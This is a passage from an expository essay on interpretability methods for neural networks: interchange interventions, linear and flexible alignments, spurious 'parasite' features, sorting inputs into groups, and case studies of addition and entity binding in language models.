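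They respond by accepting that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some recoding, because such a match provides what an interventionist wants from a causal explanation. We can control the network by setting the algorithm's variables, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. If we only wanted to explain a fixed set of answers from one network at one time, they find it hard to see what more we could ask for.

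We usually want more from an explanation than a perfect match. We observe only a sample of a system's behavior, we may want to predict how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no complete list of inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs, and it is more likely to do so if the algorithm's variables correspond to "vehicles", or carriers of information, that are native to how the system works.

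One of their examples is a circuit that checks whether the left pair match and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The XNOR of these two results is true exactly when the right pair match, so a recoding turns this circuit into the original XNOR circuit. But no part of the new circuit compares the right pair by itself, so one might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the right pair match.

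New inputs can also distinguish the two circuits that fit the enlarged hand-built network. Suppose the objects can be any whole numbers and the input is (2,2,3,5). The left two objects match and the right two differ, so the XNOR circuit predicts no. The rival predicts yes, because 2 differs from 3 and 2 differs from 5. The network's output is 0.02, which means no. The recoding that made the rival fit was in effect a table of sixteen cases, and it doesn't cover this new input.

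This response seems right about explanation, but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm very weak, because being able to control a network through a flexible alignment doesn't distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. Whether the claim is substantive then depends almost entirely on which vehicles are native. Geiger, Harding and Icard think looking for variables along straight directions is partly justified, since the rest of a system can easily read information stored that way. But they expect the right restriction on alignments to vary between systems and tasks.

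### Spurious pathways under linear alignments

Restricting alignments to rotations rules out the recoding in the example above, since no single direction in that layer separates the inputs where V is 1 from those where it is 0. But it doesn't rule out every spurious match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dispute about this. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, working with Atticus Geiger, pointed out that the direction used for a swap can be a combination of two unrelated directions. One of these varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it stays inactive on ordinary inputs, but it would change the output if activated.

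The arithmetic of a swap shows how this works. When we swap one coordinate under a linear alignment, the new state of the layer is

new = base + ⟨r, source − base⟩ w.

The swap measures how far the source differs from the base along a direction r, and moves the base by that amount along a direction w. With a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. Suppose a network's state has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input and affects nothing, while the second is always 0 but would change the answer if it were positive. We swap along the direction halfway between the two positive coordinate axes. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 1). The answer changes, even though the base and source differ only in a coordinate that the network never uses.

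Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a result is not flawed just because it uses directions that don't affect the output. A network's real representation of something may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues define parasite features as links that an alignment makes between a direction that separates the inputs and a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. These features raise a broader problem because both directions can be active. Their main example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model may well record the subject's gender to choose a pronoun later, and its number to choose the verb. Both directions are then active, but the model doesn't use gender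 to choose the verb.

Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the second makes the verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A general linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 1), and the model continues with "are". A rotation halfway between the two coordinates would only reach (0, 0), the boundary between singular and plural. But if the model recorded gender as −3 and 3, the same rotation would move (−3, −1) to (0, 2), which is also plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove general versions of both results, though the proof for rotations requires the two groups of inputs to be further apart.

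In a Pythia model with a billion weights, rotations followed by a linear map on just two coordinates were enough to make gender control the verb, and they worked better than rotations alone. In GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps. At the best layer, either kind of alignment made the intended verb form roughly twelve times more likely relative to the other form. The researchers mention that the rotations may also have found parasite features, but they didn't investigate this.

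It is implausible that gender determines verb number, but the second task involved a variable that could plausibly be part of a real model's algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Researchers had suggested in a published benchmark that it might use a variable for carrying a 1 into the tens, but they had not managed to align one using rotations. The more flexible maps did produce an alignment. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this usually worked.

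The researchers then trained the same kind of alignment to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each. The method therefore works even for changes a carry can't make, such as adding 7, so its success at adding 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry variable. Removing the two aligned coordinates also barely affected the model's addition, lowering its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy averaged 99.12% after removing random pairs of coordinates. The removal result is not conclusive, because other parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The model might also represent the carry in a non-linear form that these alignments can't find.

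Sutter, Yao and colleagues recommend testing any apparent variable for parasitism rather than giving up flexible alignments, which models may need. Besides removing the aligned coordinates, a researcher can move the model's state to many points in the aligned space and record the output at each. For normal subject–verb agreement, singular and plural subjects were already in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the inputs differed along one direction and the outputs along a perpendicular one. This test is useful, but one genuine example is little evidence that it is reliable. Calling a feature parasitic also requires knowing that the two directions are causally unrelated, and the researchers give sufficient conditions for that but no complete definition.

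### Several perfect explanations

Even genuine matches may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They used two methods, one that finds a part of the network that reproduces its behavior and then interprets that part, and another that starts with an algorithm and looks for an alignment with the network. Neither gave a unique result. With the first, several parts of a network could reproduce its behavior, and a single part could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

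The enlarged hand-built network has the same problem when alignments are unrestricted. Four objects can form two pairs in three ways, and each pairing gives a circuit that matches the network perfectly on inputs of 0 and 1. The three circuits can't all be right about which objects the network compares, but perfect IIA gives no reason to choose among them.

### When 85% is better evidence than 100%

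A score is stronger evidence that a network uses a certain algorithm when that score would be less likely if the network worked some other way. In an invented example, if 80% of networks that use the algorithm score at least 85% under rotations, but only 5% of other networks do, then a score in that range is sixteen times as likely if the network uses the algorithm. If every network scored 100% under unrestricted alignments, that score would be equally likely either way and would give no support. The Pythia experiments came close to this second case, since the flexible alignments matched trained and untrained models about equally well.

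A researcher who demands a 100% match and may choose any alignment will therefore tend to choose a more flexible map. If aligning variables with neurons gives an IIA of 70% and rotations give 85%, a non-linear map may reach 100%, but the last 15 points could come from the map rather than the network. In the addition example, the more flexible maps succeeded where rotations had failed, and further tests suggested that the success was spurious. But allowing only rotations can mislead too, because a network that uses an algorithm but stores its variables along curves could score badly under every rotation. An IIA of 85% under rotations is better evidence than 100% under a non-linear map only if rival algorithms and untrained networks score much lower in the same test.

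Errors still matter, because under a fixed and well-chosen class of alignments, an algorithm that matches on every intervention is more accurate than one that matches on 85%. Besides a perfect score, a defender of exactness can require researchers to fix the class of alignments in advance and to obtain the perfect match on new interventions and unfamiliar inputs. They can also require that the same search fail for rival algorithms and untrained networks, and that removing the aligned activity damage the network's performance. The carry variable in Llama would fail the last of these tests, and the ease of making it add 7 is evidence against it on the test before that.

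The theorem is compatible with the first premise of the argument from refutation, since a perfect match could be necessary for autonomy without being sufficient. But it makes the second premise, that an imperfect match gets the causal structure wrong, harder to apply. With unrestricted alignments there are no errors, so anyone who requires a perfect match must justify restricting the alignments before they can say that an algorithm fails. That justification has to appeal to simplicity, prediction on new inputs or how the network stores information, and people who accept imperfect models appeal to the same things.

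## How the match depends on the inputs tested

We can raise an imperfect score by using a flexible alignment or by dropping the inputs on which the swaps fail. Dropping inputs can be legitimate. Once we left out the faces, the XNOR circuit exactly described the network that failed on them, and a network may well use one method for small numbers and another for large ones. But almost any algorithm fits some inputs, so a good match on a selected group needs careful interpretation.

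### Adding three numbers in different orders

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it solved the task perfectly. They then tried to find out how far the addition had progressed at each of its twelve layers. Their seven candidate algorithms each have one intermediate variable. In three algorithms it is a single number, not yet added to anything, in three it is the sum of two numbers, and in one it is the total.

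Suppose the variable is X + Y, the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7. The swap replaces 6 with 12, so the algorithm predicts an answer of 12 + 8 = 20.

Up to layer 4, the single-number algorithms matched the network well, which suggests the network had not yet started adding. By layer 11, only the total could be aligned. In the layers between, every algorithm except the total matched only partly. X + Y did best among the pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can use X, but not Z, when it processes Y. The total matched perfectly at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call that algorithm trivial because it specifies no intermediate steps.

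A partial match at layer 7 could mean that the network has already added X and Y for some inputs but not others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several algorithms into one model, which divides the inputs into groups and uses a different algorithm for each. In their illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when X is larger.

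In the experiments, a program searched for the groups. For each algorithm, it ran swaps in both directions between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. It then started with the inputs that had the most successful swaps and added more as long as the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) within the group stayed above a chosen threshold. The program assigned the largest group to its algorithm and repeated the search on the remaining inputs. It assigned any inputs that didn't fit another algorithm to the trivial one.

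The threshold creates a trade-off between faithfulness, which Pîslar and colleagues measure as IIA, and strength, their term for the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers. At layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any of their component algorithms alone when the threshold was 90% or more, but had no advantage at 80%.

The same happened in a second task, in which the network evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". No single algorithm covered more than about half of them without error, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. The 88% combination used two algorithms, one in which layer 10 still holds the operator in front of X, and one in which layer 10 has already applied both that operator and the one outside the brackets.

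These results fit the idea that different inputs reach different stages of a computation at the same layer. But the groups are only lists of inputs, with no rule for assigning inputs to them.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to supply such a rule. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly and draw a graph in which two inputs are linked if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A program then searches for a large group, the target bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. It can repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Finally, they train a classifier to predict the bucket of inputs that were not in the graph.

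The first example is a version of GPT-2 small that classifies sequences of six symbols. Let p be true when the symbols in one pair differ, q when those in a second pair differ, and r when those in a third pair match. The correct answer is yes if (p and q) or r is true, and the network answers correctly 99.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a high-level model whose only variable was the answer. This model matched the network almost perfectly at the end of the sequence, but at an earlier position in layer 7 the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs into two buckets, "p and q" was false throughout the target bucket and true in the other. The layer 7 activity therefore seems to carry only r, which equals the answer whenever "p and q" is false.

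We can check this explanation against the score. If the activity carries only r, a swap combines the source's r with the base's "p and q", while the high-level model predicts the source's answer. The two disagree when the source's r is false, which happens half the time, and the inputs differ on "p and q". Since p and q are each true half the time, "p and q" is true for a quarter of inputs, and two random inputs differ on it in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8 of cases. The expected IIA is therefore 1 − ½ × 3/8 = 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the measured value. A score that seems to show a noisy record of the answer could therefore come from activity that accurately records something else.

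Next, Li and colleagues made "p and q" a separate variable. They found a nearly perfect alignment for it in layer 7 and a weaker one at an earlier position in layer 5. Sorting the inputs by the weaker alignment produced a target bucket in which p was always false, so they split the variable again. After two rounds, they had the full algorithm. They conclude that the network doesn't compute the equivalent formula (p or r) and (q or r). A search for "p or r" inside the network would test this more directly. Someone also has to recognize what the inputs in a bucket have in common, which is much easier for researchers who wrote the formula.

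In the second example, Llama 3.1 8B completes a sentence about the language spoken in a city. The activity for the city's name also carries its country, continent and time zone. Li and colleagues used a variant of distributed alignment search meant to change the language without changing the other facts. On new swaps, the IIA was only 14.3%. Yet the search found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA.

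### What a search for good groups can show

Some of this success could come from the search itself. Suppose we have 64 inputs, and each pair has an 80% chance of passing in both directions, independently of every other pair. Even though there is no structure to find, an exhaustive search would typically find a group of 17 or 18 inputs, over a quarter of the total, in which every swap succeeds. A second algorithm of the same quality could cover about 15 of the remaining inputs, bringing the total to about half of the 64. Pîslar and colleagues' figure of 88% is well above that, but their swaps may also have passed more than 80% of the time. For a fair comparison, we would run the same search after shuffling which pairs fail.

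Dividing the inputs also reduces the number of swaps we test. If we split 1,000 inputs into two equal groups and test only within each group, we ignore half of all possible swaps. With ten groups we ignore 90%. With 1,000 groups of one input each, every remaining swap replaces a value with itself, so every algorithm that gives the right answers passes. Pîslar and colleagues' combined models make no usable prediction for swaps between groups, because a variable has no value on inputs assigned to a different algorithm. Their measure of strength counts the inputs a model covers, and it doesn't fall as the groups become smaller.

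The remaining swaps may also be too easy a test. In the postage example, a swap between two parcels of the same weight class should have left the price unchanged, so it could not show that the weight class mattered. The table gives the score that a swap with no effect would get in each of Li and colleagues' buckets.

| Bucket | Values of the variable in the bucket | Score of a swap that does nothing |
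|---|---|---|
| Logic task, "p and q" false | yes and no, about equally often | about 50% |
| Logic task, "p and q" true | only yes | 100% |
| English-speaking cities | almost only English | nearly 100% |
| Spanish-speaking cities | almost only Spanish | nearly 100% |

Only the first bucket tests the alignment. In the others, we would expect a nearly perfect score even if the aligned activity had nothing to do with the variable. The overall score for cities could also arise this way. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking, 20% were Spanish-speaking and the rest were split among many other languages, a swap that did nothing would score a little over 13%, since 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. These shares are invented, but they show that an IIA of 14.3% may have little to do with the alignment.

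Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the alignment works mainly when both cities share a language and doesn't represent language in general. Their method is useful here because it reveals why the alignment fails. The result doesn't show that the alignment works for English and Spanish.

The classifier solves one of these problems by testing whether the search only picked out lucky pairs. If it had, there would be no pattern to learn, and the classifier would do no better than chance on new inputs. For the cities, it assigned 90% of new inputs to the right bucket. With a classifier, researchers can also predict where a high-level model should fit. Otherwise, they could say only that it fits where it fits, which is as empty as saying that a law holds unless something interferes.

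However, an easy test is still easy with the classifier. If the classifier has learned to recognize English-speaking cities, it will correctly predict that swaps between them succeed, even if the swaps do nothing. It also learns from the same kind of inputs as those in the graph, all of which the network answered correctly, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar inputs or the network's mistakes. The information it uses to draw the boundary also matters. In the logic task, one classifier used the truth of p, q and r, which people can state in the algorithm's terms. Another used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity as a large set of mostly inactive features. The two classifiers largely agreed. When only the second kind works, researchers need lower-level information to know where the high-level model applies.

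### Three accounts of addition in language models

If different algorithms fit different inputs, researchers who study different inputs may reach different conclusions about the same ability. Three studies of arithmetic in language models seem at first to disagree in this way.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve arithmetic problems like 226 − 68. They first located the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, these parts alone accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it had answered correctly. They then found that many of the individual neurons with the largest effects respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to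 the probability of 158. The researchers' program matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this type. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized list.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that language models add using a single algorithm, called Clock. In this account, a model represents a number by its position on a helix, which works like a set of dials with different numbers of positions. To add 6 to 8, the model starts with each dial set to 8 and turns it six places. A dial with ten positions then shows 4, a dial with two positions shows "even", and a dial with a hundred positions shows roughly 14. Together, the dials identify the answer. The main evidence is that middle layers build a helix for the sum and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a helix described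 by nine numbers fits the activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

This method would not need to carry a 1 from one column to the next. That may be why earlier attempts to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B produced only an alignment that worked equally well for changes a carry could never make.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) extended the dial account to questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama 3.1 8B seems to compute 6 + 8 = 14 with ordinary base-10 addition and then convert 14 into February, rather than move six places around the circle in which it represents the months. When the researchers copied the aligned activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, it produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting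 answers that were exactly 100 too high as correct.

The model used the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Feucht and colleagues traced much of it to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching off these neurons reduced the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

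They also looked at questions the model gets wrong, which the other methods leave out. The model often fails when asked for the month twenty months after October. In 63% of such failures, copying the activity into a plain sum still produced the correct total, which is 30 in this example. A two-step algorithm, which adds the numbers and then converts the total to a month, therefore describes some of the failures too, and places the error in the second step.

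The two accounts seem to conflict partly because they describe parts of different sizes. One of the 28 neurons is active when an even number is added to an odd one. Nikankin and colleagues could call this a heuristic, but the neuron is also half of a two-position dial. Switching off this neuron and its partner, which is active for even sums, shifted probability towards neighboring answers of the wrong parity, as expected under both accounts. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons form groups, one for each dial, and that the combined effect of each group points to the right position. A collection of heuristics can therefore carry out an algorithm if their effects combine in this way.

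The studies also cover different inputs. Nikankin and colleagues tested all four operations on numbers up to 1,000 and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation. Feucht and colleagues tested addition of numbers up to 100 and related questions about time. They suspect that they missed neurons for dials with more positions, because keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers were large. Such a study could easily miss a neuron for results between 150 and 180. So the dials could explain small sums well while the model uses other rules for much of subtraction or multiplication.

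One disagreement remains. On the heuristics account, the rules are independent and their effects add up, whereas on the Clock account the dials are central to the computation. If the dials determine the answer, setting all of them to a different sum should be enough to change it. When Feucht and colleagues tried this, the answers moved to the new sum, but only after they made the signal ten times as strong as the original. They think the dials alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. This result supports the dials as a real part of the mechanism, but it is also compatible with the view of Nikankin and colleagues, who described earlier findings like these as one part of something more complex.

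### Predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs

A stricter test is whether a high-level model that fits familiar inputs can predict anything about unfamiliar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used partial high-level models to predict when a language model would answer correctly. In one of the paper's five tasks, the language model must say whether an item's price lies between two dollar amounts. The researchers then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. This shouldn't change the answer, but changes of this kind lower the language model's accuracy.

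Their best method takes the activity aligned with the algorithm's variable from the model's run on a new input and copies it into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answers correctly. If those runs then produce the answer the model gave to the new input, the activity is having its usual effect, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. If they don't, the model has probably stopped using the algorithm. Researchers can therefore check separately for each input whether the algorithm seems to be running, rather than defining the high-level model's domain as a fixed list.

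Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On familiar inputs, methods based on aligned activity did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs they clearly outperformed earlier methods, and the best one raised the average AUROC by 13.84%. This is good evidence for partial high-level models, because the methods predicted the network's own successes and failures rather than the results of more swaps. In some of the tasks, researchers had identified only part of the mechanism.

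The advantage is less reliable for computer code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and give a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. They then tried to predict which verdicts were right. Their high-level model has one variable, the verdict, which they aligned with six coordinates in a layer.

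For Qwen3-Coder, a simple classifier that used the six aligned coordinates and was trained on programs in one language reached an average AUROC of 0.73 on programs in another. A classifier that used the whole layer reached 0.67, and the model's own confidence reached 0.64. Random sets of six coordinates did no better than the whole layer, so the alignment had found something useful. For gpt-oss, no method was clearly best. The Qwen3-Coder classifiers fell to chance or slightly below when the problems changed from competition puzzles to practical programming tasks. Even where the aligned coordinates helped, they mostly identified problems on which the verdicts were unreliable, and they were much worse at picking out the wrong verdicts among several on the same problem.

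The most important result for high-level models is that high IIA did not ensure good prediction in a new programming language. In the later layers of gpt-oss that Campos and colleagues tested, swapping the six coordinates changed the verdict as intended 91% to 95% of the time (their IIA), but these coordinates predicted correct verdicts in the new language no better than random coordinates did. Coordinates from earlier layers predicted better, although their IIA was only 54% to 64%.

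Campos and colleagues explain that a high IIA shows that the coordinates control the verdict, not that they carry information about whether it is right. One possible reason is that the model has already computed its verdict by the later layers, so the coordinates encode the verdict but little about how the model reached it. The high-level model would then be close to the trivial one in the addition task, which matched at every layer because it contained only the total. This can't be the whole explanation, since the coordinates with the highest IIA in Qwen3-Coder remained useful. But a high IIA on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee useful predictions about unfamiliar ones.

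### Discovery or rescue

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about a network should go no further than the interventions that support them. If an intervention makes a language model refuse harmful requests, this shows that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. By this standard, it is reasonable to restrict a high-level model to the inputs on which it works.

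But a restriction can also protect a failed claim. Suppose someone claims that an alignment represents the language of a city, learns that the IIA is 14.3%, and then claims only that it represents language within English-speaking cities and within Spanish-speaking cities, taken separately. The new claim excludes exactly the swaps that refuted the old one. It is safer only because it can hardly be tested, since nearly every swap that could have changed the language is gone.

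In the logic task, restricting the claim to certain inputs exposed it to new tests. Once Li and colleagues had noticed that the alignment worked when "p and q" was false, they could expect the network to hold "p and q" somewhere else, so they looked for it and found it. The restricted model also passed tests that used swaps between inputs with different answers, which it could easily have failed. The exception for long carries in the adding network was likewise a discovery, because its explanation, that the carry weakens, also predicted the effects of other interventions.

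The groups that Pîslar and colleagues found are harder to classify. Their explanation, that inputs reach different stages at the same layer, was plausible before the search because the scores changed gradually from layer to layer. They could also test it by following inputs across layers. If the network has already added X and Y for an input at layer 7, that input should rarely return at layer 8 to the group in which X is still separate. If inputs moved back and forth between the groups, the groups would more likely be a product of the search.

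## What the unexplained remainder shows

Even with a reasonable alignment and a sensible choice of inputs, a high-level model usually leaves some of a network's behavior or activity unexplained. It is natural to take this residual as a sign of another, undiscovered mechanism. John Stuart Mill turned this kind of reasoning into a rule, the method of residues, which subtracts from a phenomenon whatever the known causes explain and attributes the rest to the remaining causes.

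Astronomers reasoned this way twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus was drifting from the path that Newton's laws predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed a sighting. Mercury's residual was real, but it came from an error in Newton's theory of gravity, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it without another planet.

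The loan network has a residual like Mercury's. If we subtract the two scores from the network's total, md/4 is left over. This remainder comes from an interaction between the two scores already in the high-level model, not from a third score.

### Four explanations of a failed swap

Suppose a language model reads a list of twenty facts and answers a question about one of them. In our high-level model, the language model finds the fact by its position in the list. We swap the activity aligned with position in 1,000 runs, and in 200 of them the answer does not match the fact at the new position. A second mechanism is one of four possible explanations for those 200 runs.

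The algorithm may be right but the alignment, the map from its variables to the network, may be wrong, as when we aligned B₁ with one hidden unit instead of two. A better map should then remove the failures without any change to the algorithm, including on swaps not used to fit the map. Because a flexible enough map can also make a wrong algorithm fit, the new map should still fail for rival algorithms.

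The intervention itself may cause the failure, because a swap can put a network into a state that no input produces. This is why the tiny AND network failed some of its swaps. This explanation is more likely if failures become more frequent as the altered state moves further from natural ones, or if other disturbances of the same size do equal harm. The second comparison depends on which disturbances we choose. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) describe Wes Gurnee's finding that replacing a model's activity with an approximate reconstruction harmed its predictions more than random changes of the same size did. The difference disappeared when later researchers used random changes that pointed from one real state of the model towards another.

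The residual may be the sum of many small, unrelated contributions. If so, removing any one would change few answers, and a pattern found in half of the failures would not carry over to the other half. This explanation is hard to establish because the failures could still follow a pattern that depends on a variable nobody has thought of.

A coherent second mechanism should do better than this and predict which wrong answer the model gives. If the 200 wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nineteen facts, each fact would come up about 11 times. If we use a proposed mechanism to predict one fact in advance for each failure, and 150 of the predictions are correct, scattered contributions can't be the explanation. Changing the mechanism's variable should then change those answers in the predicted way.

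### Looking up an entity in a list

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) ran experiments of this type on entity binding, the task of tracking what belongs with what. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model should answer "Ann" when asked who loves pie. Earlier studies had found that models represent the position of the relevant group, here the second, and then retrieve the name from it. The best evidence for this came from lists of two or three groups. With twenty groups, the positional account still worked near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the model's behavior.

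Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two further mechanisms. The lexical mechanism carries forward the entity in the question and searches for the group that contains it. The reflexive mechanism carries forward a pointer to the answer itself. The models need this pointer because they can pass information only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the activity at "Tim" can't include anything about tea, so a search for who loves tea would find nothing to match there. Some earlier step has to locate the name and pass on a pointer to it.

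All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary question, so the researchers needed swaps for which the mechanisms would lead to different answers. In one example, the base list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activity at the last word of the source into the base run.

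| What the copied activity carries | Where it leads in the base list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the group | The second group | jam |
| The entity in the question | Ann's group | ale |
| A pointer to the answer | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's group, as before | tea |

In the middle of the list, the model often gave the answers that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms predicted. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, as the argument about word order suggests, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last. The pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. Poor alignment is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers copied all the activity at that word and layer without fitting a rotation.

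The swap might have produced "pie" by copying the finished answer rather than a pointer. To test this, the researchers changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the base list. A copied answer should still make the model output "cod", while a pointer would have nothing to point to. At the layer they had been using, the model did not output "cod". It did one layer later, so the earlier result can't be explained by a general tendency not to output words missing from the list.

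### How much each correction explains

The researchers then combined the mechanisms in one high-level model, which gives every group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · 1(i = l) + w_ref(r) · 1(i = r).

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups p, l and r, respectively. N is a bell curve centered on p, whose width σ depends on p. The function 1( ) adds its weight only to the group indicated. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to 70% of their data, then tested the fitted model on held-out data using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table averages their results for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, over the three places an answer can have in its group.

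| High-level model | Similarity to the network |
|---|---|
| Position only, all probability on one group | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, spread over nearby groups | 0.76 |
| All three mechanisms, position on one group | 0.85 |
| All three mechanisms, position spread over nearby groups | 0.95 |

The original positional account does worse than assigning every group the same probability, partly because it assigns all the probability to one group. Spreading out the positional signal and fitting its strength improves its predictions substantially, even without the other mechanisms. In the middle of a long list, the network seems to represent only roughly where the group is. The wrong answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted also tended to come from groups close to the indicated position. The residual therefore came partly from a mistake about the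 mechanism researchers already knew, as with Mercury, and partly from two mechanisms they had left out.

The added terms also behave as the proposed mechanisms should. Removing the lexical term lowers the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer comes last in its group, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it comes first. Removing the reflexive term lowers it from 0.94 to 0.92 when the answer comes last and from 0.95 to 0.69 when it comes first. Fitting a few extra numbers to noise would probably not produce this reversal.

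The figure of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds because each comparison uses probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so the combined model could match the averages and still be wrong about many individual prompts. The model also has 44 adjustable parameters for a list of twenty groups. The figure of 0.44 understates how well the positional account would do on ordinary questions, because the swaps deliberately put the mechanisms in conflict.

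Li and colleagues later applied their bucketing method to the positional account, using the same task with ten groups. Only 24% of input pairs passed swaps in both directions. The account worked mainly for the first three groups and the last. Among inputs selected by a rule for those four positions, IIA was 90% and 81% of pairs passed in both directions. Selecting inputs by features of the network's internal activity raised these figures to 98% and 97%.

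This is a harder test than the one for English-speaking cities. If the four positions are equally common, a swap that did nothing would score only about 25%. The better result from internal features suggests that whether the positional account holds depends on more than a group's place in the list. But this result only identifies the unexplained cases more precisely. Finding the mechanisms behind them required swaps for which the lexical and reflexive accounts made separate predictions.

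Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups. The three mechanisms still described the model's behavior at first, but by about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened and the positional signal had almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. This is plausible, but an experiment with filler doesn't show that the same thing happens in ordinary documents.

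### Heads that take over and heads that push back

A residual can also appear only when researchers remove part of a model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about giving. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. Across such sentences, the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

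Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, which should eliminate the answer if those heads are responsible for it. Other heads that normally don't copy the name then began to copy it. They called these heads backup name movers.

Removing a head by setting its output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. The researchers therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the information that the head outputs a name but not which name, so crude damage to the network is less likely. Still, the backup heads take on their role only because of the intervention. They are a real second mechanism for producing the name, but they contribute little to explaining why the undisturbed network outputs "Mary".

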